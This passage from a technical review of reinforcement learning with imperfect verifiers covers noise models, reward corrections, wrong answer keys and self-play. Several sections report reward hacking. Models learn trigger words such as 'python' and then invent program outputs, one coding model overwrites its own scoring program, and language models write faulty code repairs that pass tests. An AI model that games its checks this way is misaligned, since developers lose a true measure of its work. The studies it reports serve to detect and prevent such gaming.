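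These tasks are far shorter than a working day. Tan and colleagues' WebShop agents took about six to eight steps per attempt, and the *Self-Credit* agents took about 38 on BrowseComp-Plus. A person could probably do most of the household and shopping tasks within minutes. Longer tasks would give these methods more steps to distinguish between, but attempts would also diverge more and succeed less often. Du and colleagues acknowledge that even their method gets no signal when every attempt to finish fails.

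## How much random error can a learner tolerate?

Even immediate feedback may be wrong. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a language model acting as judge may accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

### A verifier that flips verdicts

The simplest model of such errors treats the verifier as a noisy channel, which takes the correct verdict and flips it at random with a fixed probability. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong answer earns an average of FPR. The gap between the two is *Youden's index*:

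J = (1 − FNR) − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that tosses a coin or accepts everything, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J (1 minus the two error rates) was about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

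### Slower, stalled or reversed learning

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a verifier that is equally generous to all answers has no effect on the update. Only the gap J matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how the share of wrong answers to a problem, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × J/σ(p) × p²(1 − p)²

- The learning rate η sets the overall speed.
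- J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, their share only drifts by chance, and if J is negative, they take over.
- σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, by which GRPO divides.
- One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the learner needs both right and wrong answers to compare. The other arises because a change in the model's internal scores barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

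A fuller version of the equation also accounts for how the answers are spread out. If the model has many ways of being wrong, wrong answers disappear more slowly.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result. They estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, their equation does give half the noise-free speed on a problem the model solves half the time, but only about a quarter on a problem it solves 5% of the time. The equation assumes very large groups, however, and the same calculation for groups of eight gives about 42% of the noise-free speed on the harder problem.

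They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped these verdicts independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and eight answers per problem. The table shows how many of 594 held-out problems the models then solved at the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

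| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts, and for positive J the gain was roughly proportional to J. But the noisy runs ended well below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data are too few to tell whether they would have caught up.

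The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation suggests, possibly because failing models write longer answers. Answers over the length limit automatically get a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which the σ in the equation can explain. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, rewards vary much more with a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers than with one that rejects 70% of right answers, and GRPO divides by that larger spread. By the equation, the model would learn 2.3 times as fast with the verifier that rejects right answers, although in groups of eight the figure is only about 1.25. On problems that the model nearly always solves, it would learn faster with the verifier that accepts wrong answers.

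In this experiment, Rad and colleagues left out the penalty that many training setups add for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, learning stops where the reward's push away from the starting model equals the penalty's pull back toward it. Noise that reduces J moves this point closer to the starting model, so it lowers both the final accuracy and the speed of learning.

### Two ways to correct the reward

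If developers know the error rates, they can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each observed reward R with

(R − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the denominator is 0.5. A reward of 1 becomes 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. The averages are then correct:

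- Right answers: 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1
- Wrong answers: 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0

The correction doesn't recover lost information. Under this noise model, the uncorrected rewards already push the learner in the right direction on average, but more weakly. The correction restores the full strength but also magnifies the noise, because it puts the two possible rewards 2 apart instead of 1. At J = 0.1, they would be 10 apart.

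The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in this example. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0, and wrong answers get 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.5. On average, training therefore pushes down wrong answers and does not directly push right answers up or down. Right answers still become more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

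GRPO's normalization cancels both corrections if developers apply them before it. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight answers. The backward correction turns the rewards into two 1.6s and six −0.4s, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.866. The normalized scores are (1.6 − 0.1)/0.866 = +1.73 and (−0.4 − 0.1)/0.866 = −0.58, the same as without the correction. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as the weights in the update, scaled by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

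To estimate the false negative rate during training, they use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model overturns 10 of 60 sampled rejections. That suggests about 100 of the 600 rejections are false negatives, for a rate of 100/(400 + 100) = 20%.

With this estimate, the forward correction raised each of four models' average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an uncorrected rule-based checker. Simply accepting the answers that the second model approved did worse than the checker alone for three of the four. However, the corrected versions also drop GRPO's usual normalization, which may account for some of the gain.

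In another test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. J was positive for both groups, yet training without correcting for the errors lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The guarantee for positive J assumes that errors don't depend on what the answer looks like. If they do, a model can learn to exploit them.

### Gains from random rewards

According to the theory, a learner shouldn't improve if its rewards are unrelated to its answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that did. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct verdicts. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the answer's format raised it by 13.8.

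Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a bias in GRPO's clipping, the rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping can therefore restrict unusual choices more than habitual ones, so random rewards strengthen the model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of writing code as part of its reasoning. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the researchers, reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers with such code from about 65% to over 90%.

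*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Its main evidence, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal layers and also argues that spurious rewards activate memorized shortcuts.

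*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and it used training data that its authors believe was uncontaminated. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, so the result is better evidence about Qwen2.5-Math than about how much noise learners in general can tolerate.

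### Flips that change from one attempt to the next

Experiments that corrupt only some of the verdicts give better evidence on tolerance. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

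Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up in training, they reversed the test results for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability (the noise rate). The average score on 90 held-out problems stayed within 1 point of the score from noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is considerable. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

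Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every GRPO score in it. At a noise rate of 30%, the average score is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the clean score, and this factor equals J. This kind of noise is also relatively mild because, if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, reversing their rewards leaves them equal and produces no update.

When answers are flipped individually rather than in whole groups, with a 10% chance per answer, a group of eight wrong answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one false success. If there is only one, it scores +2.65. The resulting updates point in random directions and tend to cancel, but they add noise. In two runs with 10% of answers flipped individually, Plesner and colleagues measured a best score of 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group flips and 90.0% for clean training.

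Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging study, in which independent random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed amount of training, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup caused part of the drop.

### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) objects that random flips are a poor model of real errors. A rule-based checker with a wrong answer in its key makes the same mistake every time.

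Zhu and Kang also checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They then used language models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to clean the whole set, removing 16.4% of it and leaving 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

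Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these problems scored lower than the same model trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME contest problems and 8.5 on AMC contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the expected format. Smaller shares of wrong answers lowered scores less, by an average of 1.5 points at 10%.

Zhu and Kang go too far in concluding that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. Correct answers mixed in with the wrong labels can help explain the 24.1-point gain from incorrect labels, but not the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, which used no labels. Zhu and Kang did test random integers as answer keys, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. But that test differs from random rewards, because a random key rejects nearly every answer, while a random reward accepts answers regardless of what they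 are.

Their evidence from real data is harder to dismiss. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the originals had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test set.

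### Why repeated errors do more damage

Suppose a model tries a right method 24 times and a wrong method 24 times. If the verifier flips 20% of verdicts at random, it accepts the right method about 19 times and the wrong one about 5 times, so the learner can still tell them apart. If the answer key instead contains the wrong method's result, the verifier accepts the wrong method all 24 times and never accepts the right one, so more attempts only reinforce the mistake.

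Averaging Youden's index (J) over many problems can hide the ones on which learning goes in the wrong direction. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the answer key lists 15, and the model answers 12 in 40% of attempts, 15 in 30% and something else in the rest. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 and learning goes in the wrong direction on this problem. If one key in ten is wrong in this way and the rest are correct, the average J is still 0.85.

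The source of the wrong answers may matter too. Zhu and Kang took theirs from the model itself, so the model could easily reproduce them, and it earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct answer keys. Its answers also became less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

The forward correction didn't help with wrong keys, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Unlike correcting the data, it can't identify which keys are wrong, because it gives every accepted answer the same weight.

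This explanation reconciles most of the results, and Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion. But the experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, and none varied only whether the errors repeated. Some repeated errors are also less harmful than others. A rule-based checker that always rejects an unusual notation withholds credit for some right answers but doesn't reward a particular wrong one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting these rejections raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%, a smaller difference than Zhu and Kang found for answer keys that were all wrong.

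## What happens when the verifier errs in a way the model can learn?

A wrong entry in an answer key misleads a model on one problem, but other verifier flaws affect many problems. If a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word, for example, a model can learn to produce that word. Training then changes how often the verifier is wrong, so an error rate measured beforehand is no longer accurate.

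### How J can fall from 0.95 to 0

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.95, and the model starts out right 20% of the time. If the verifier's errors are random, it keeps accepting 5% of wrong answers whatever the model does, and the model gradually stops giving wrong answers.

Now suppose the verifier accepts exactly those wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. They make up 4% of all answers at the start, and GRPO gives them the same score as right answers. If training multiplies the share of every kind of accepted answer by the same factor, the shares change like this:

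| Growth of accepted answers | Right | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 0.95 |
| ×2 | 40% | 8% | 52% | 13% | 0.87 |
| ×3 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 30% | 0.70 |
| ×4 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0.20 |
| ×4.17 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy rose the whole time J was falling. By the last row, the verifier accepts all of the model's remaining wrong answers. Every answer earns 1, so σ is zero in every group and learning stops with a sixth of the answers wrong.

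A sixth of the accepted answers were wrong from the start, and that share is the same in every row. J was still high, at 0.95, because most wrong answers were of a kind the verifier rejected. If the phrase were easier to learn than the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would grow, and the model could end up producing little besides the phrase.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

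Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 updates with DAPO, and each update used four answers to each of 64 new problems. They also used the verifier without the planted errors to record how many answers were actually correct.

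They describe four outcomes. In *ideal* training, the verifier makes almost no errors. In *delayed* training, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
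|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
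| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delayed" may understate the effect on OLMo when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. The model ended 13.5 points below the ideal run, though it might have caught up with more training. Otherwise the pattern was fairly robust, holding across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same outcomes in a shorter run.

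### Why "Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes

Both models learned a style of answering along with the trigger word. After training with "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every answer received a reward of 1, so the model stopped improving. After training with "python", the model wrote a short program and then made up its output, because it could not run code. In the example that Egashira and colleagues print, it answered −33.054 to a sum whose correct result is 79.637. Nearly every such answer also received a reward of 1, so no signal remained to restore correct arithmetic.

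To measure this difference, they define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average score an exact verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in three right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantage is −0.5.

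They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. These four phrases illustrate the results:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

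Phrases that accompanied right answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common. Rewarding "reason step by", for example, taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. When phrases that accompanied wrong answers were rarer, the model tended to drop them, even though the verifier rewarded them every time they appeared. Presumably the more common right answers spread faster, and a model that is usually right gains almost nothing by adding a rewarded phrase.

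When the trigger word "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was close to ideal. The plateaus also became milder as the triggers became less reliable.

A likely reason is that right answers still earned a reward of 1 every time, which gave them an advantage over made-up program output that they didn't have when the word always worked. But even when the word worked only half the time, it initially earned a higher average reward than an ordinary attempt, which was right only about one time in five. The average reward at the start therefore can't fully explain why the models didn't learn to use the word.

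### Why false negatives mostly cause delay

When a verifier rejects some correct answers, the model can earn the reward only by answering correctly and avoiding whatever triggers the rejection. In the run that penalized a formula marker, the model first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as in the ideal run.

Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme version in which the verifier rejected every answer in English. The false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

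This depends on the model having some way around the error. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer to geometry problems, the training gives the model no signal for learning geometry. The workaround may also be unwelcome, since few users would want an arithmetic model that avoids their language.

### Weak tests for real programming problems

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring verifier errors. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a follow-up project, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Of an untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. A wrong program that passes the original tests will pass them every time it is run.

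Zhang preregistered the experiment's main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. Half the runs rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for passing the original tests, and the other half rewarded it for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the 400 updates and the five random seeds.

Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 held-out problems. The models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That limit was generous, because training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points on average. A loss of 0.7 points, which the interval allows, would be about a third of that gain.

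The original tests still rewarded many bad programs, and training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and classified 47.6% as truly wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests. For example, one problem is to find the longest run of capital letters, but a bug in its reference solution made the expected answers wrong in 48 of its 102 extra tests. Under the first version of the review rules, 68.8% of the programs were classified as wrong, so the share depends heavily on how carefully the reviewer checks the tests as well as the programs.

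### Selecting old errors or teaching new ones

In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stricter extra tests. Only those programs received positive scores in these groups, so a model could have learned to produce more and more of them.

Zhang found no sign of this. Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In the worked example above, the mix also stays constant, because right answers and accepted wrong answers grow at the same rate. On the problem with the largest recurring error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one program to repeat.

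Zhang also looked for the characteristic wrong outputs of 11 problems in programs from three untrained models. On 9 of the 11 problems, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the original tests as it was after training. Pooling the samples differently reduces the count to 7. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. This fits the data, although training can also make a model more likely to repeat old errors in ways that these counts are too coarse to detect.

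Two other small models also showed no growth in longer runs of 800 updates. The evidence is fairly good for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but the Llama-3.2-1B experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result provides little evidence about whether a stronger model would find exploits in the tests for a large software project.

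### Errors that work on every problem

The two experiments most likely turned out so differently because one error applied much more widely than the other. A model that learns to write "Certainly" gets the reward on every arithmetic problem, whereas an incorrect program that passes three weak tests gets no reward on the next problem, so the model can't learn a general habit from it.

Gupta and Joshi instead distinguish errors by whether the model can find and reproduce them, and they class Zhang's weak tests as errors that a model can't exploit. But Zhang's models produced those wrong programs from the beginning and received the reward. It seems more accurate to ask whether one learned behavior triggers the error across many problems.

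Other results in their survey support this. In one study, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept answers with a typical reasoning opener, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, a coding model could overwrite the program that scored it, which works on any problem. It did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate was 1.2%, so programming tasks aren't inherently safe from collapse.

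The amount left to learn may also matter. With an exact verifier, the arithmetic models improved by 65 to 77 points, so a faulty verifier could greatly reduce their improvement. Zhang's models gained only about 2 points even with the better tests. An experiment that varied only how many problems an error affected would distinguish these explanations, but neither study included one.

### What a check before training can predict

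As a low-compute check, Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted fairly well which problems would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives.

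A small sample misses many leaks, however. The typical problem with no apparent leak had only 14 passing programs to examine. If 5% of passing programs are wrong, a sample of 14 will contain no wrong programs about half the time. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 problems that had looked clean.

The check also predicted where false positives would appear, but not how much harm they would do. On held-out problems with leaky original tests, Qwen scored 1.60 points lower when trained on the original tests than when trained on the extra tests, while DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.39 points higher. Neither difference is firmly established.

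Sampling ordinary attempts can't reveal an exploit that the untrained model never tries, so some researchers attack the verifier deliberately. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write faulty repairs for 49 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Repairs that behaved differently from the correct one passed the tests for 22.4% of the bugs when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, and for 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. Many of these differences were on unusual inputs. On cases that the bug report described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. Both rates rose with Sonnet 5.5, so a low result may mean only that the attacker was weak.

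A simpler method is to generate many variations of wrong answers automatically and see which ones pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Jaideep Ray, 2026) tested this on small verifiers with planted bugs. In the verifiers for maths answers and for commands to other software, a random search found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials. The bugs were deliberately easy to trigger, so the result doesn't show how quickly a search would succeed on a carefully built verifier.

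Fixing a verifier that accepts wrong answers can make it reject correct ones. In Ray's comparison of two existing maths verifiers, the stricter one accepted no wrong answers but could parse only 76% of all answers, compared with 90% for the other. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a language model wrote to block faulty repairs also rejected the correct repair. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches this mistake.

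*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that a verifier with few errors overall can have very different values of J in different languages. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee better training either. In another arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward now pushed them towards guessing too high or too low.

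The same verifier flaw can also make one model collapse and leave another unharmed. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the "python" trigger, the model never wrote the word, and training went about as well as with an exact verifier. Checking the verifier alone would not have distinguished this model from the two that collapsed.

These results are a reason to repeat the check during training, on the model's latest answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates at the start and end of training. A developer could also periodically check a random sample of accepted answers with a more reliable method. If a sample of 59 contains no wrong answers, the share of wrong answers among all accepted ones is below 5% with 95% confidence. A rise in that share would be an early sign that the model is learning the verifier's error.

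The problem may be harder to fix if it is found late, though. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing this once every ten updates was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it every second update. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger in their answers and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

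## What happens when self-play has no referee?

In chess and Go, the rules determine the result of every game a program plays against itself. Language models can also produce their own training material, by playing against copies of themselves or writing their own problems, but they still need a way to determine which attempts earn a reward. Depending on the method, the reward comes from the rules of a game, a program that runs code, a vote among the model's own answers, or a model acting as judge. Votes and model judges can share the model's mistakes because, unlike game rules and code, they depend on a model's judgment.

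### Game rules

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. In each game, one model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and the game software updated the position. The only reward came at the end of the game. Each side received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and this reward applied to every turn that side had taken.

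Moving first is often an advantage, so SPIRAL subtracts from each reward the running average for that game and role. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second averages −0.3, a win worth +1 counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

Self-play training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it included no benchmark problems. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score to only 39.7%. Training against a fixed Gemini model also helped less than self-play. The model trained this way went from winning 0% of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as learning to exploit a static opponent. Self-play helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less, improving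 it by only 2.0 points.

The rules determine who won, but not whether the winner reasoned well. A model can win with a poor argument if its opponent argues worse. Habits that win games may also only partly carry over to other tasks. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the model's games but only 28% of its maths solutions.

### A program that runs code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use Python as the referee. One model writes the tasks and solves them:

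1. The model proposes a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. It discards programs that crash, use risky system functions or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model then sees part of this record and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
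4. Python checks the answer.

The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it always or never solves a task, the proposal earns 0. Otherwise, the proposal earns 1 minus the success rate, so a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one it solves seven times earns 0.125.

The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks.

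Python can determine what a program outputs, but not whether predicting that output teaches anything useful. A program that returns heads or tails at random also passes the two-run test half the time, and the model is then graded against an output it could only guess. Python also scores only the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, and the reward did nothing to discourage them.

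### A vote among the model's own answers

Many questions have a definite answer that no available program can check. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. GRPO updates the model using these rewards, and the vote is repeated with the updated model's answers.

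On the AIME 2024 maths contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% by training on the contest questions without their answers. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the same model gained 21 points on another maths benchmark from random rewards. But the method also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on four benchmarks from 26.8% to 35.0%.

Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Even when a label is wrong, most of the model's wrong answers will differ from it if they are scattered, so they correctly earn a reward of 0.

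This figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose 4 of 64 answers are right, 11 give the same wrong answer and the other 49 are all different. The vote picks the answer that appeared 11 times. The 49 scattered answers correctly earn 0, so 77% of the rewards are correct, but all the positive rewards go to wrong answers. Youden's index, J, is 0 − 11/60 = −0.18, so training on this question pushes the model in the wrong direction.

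The same is true of any question with a wrong label and at least one right answer, so the improvement has to come from elsewhere. Most likely, the model learns from questions on which the vote is right, which then corrects some of the other votes. In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, single answers and the vote became more accurate together. A smaller model also gained more on the easiest level of MATH-500 (45 points) than on the hardest (17 points). Its answers to the easiest problems became 73% shorter, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the length limit.

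*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can reinforce itself by earning rewards and gaining a larger share of later votes. It uses an external tool to check answers before they count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead rewards an answer only if the agreement is strong, and marks some answers as likely to be wrong.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model write the questions as well. A copy called the Challenger earns the most for questions on which half of the ten answers from another copy, the Solver, agree:

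reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Here p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. A question with five matches out of ten earns a reward of 1, and one with eight earns 0.4, before subtracting any penalty for repetitive questions. The Solver then trains on questions with three to seven matches, using its most common answer as the label.

This rule selects questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, but p measures agreement among the answers rather than their accuracy. Five matching answers can all be wrong, and three votes for an answer are only weak evidence that it is correct. The method therefore trains on the questions with the least certain labels, apart from those it discards as too hard.

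R-Zero still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's maths average from 42.6% to between 49% and 50%. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero, which has an outside referee, reached 46.4% with the same model, so a referee did not guarantee a better result in a short run. In longer runs, R-Zero's performance declined at every model size, after one round for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and after three for the one with 4 billion.

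A few reliable labels may delay this decline. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from easy problems with known answers, which make up 10% of the labelled data, and the accuracy of the labels it then generated rose over three rounds. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran this method for longer in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors had accumulated in the labels.

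### A model that judges its own answers

In *self-rewarding* training, a model scores its own answers, usually without an answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect correctness. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 training questions four times each and judged every answer. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers to the same question.

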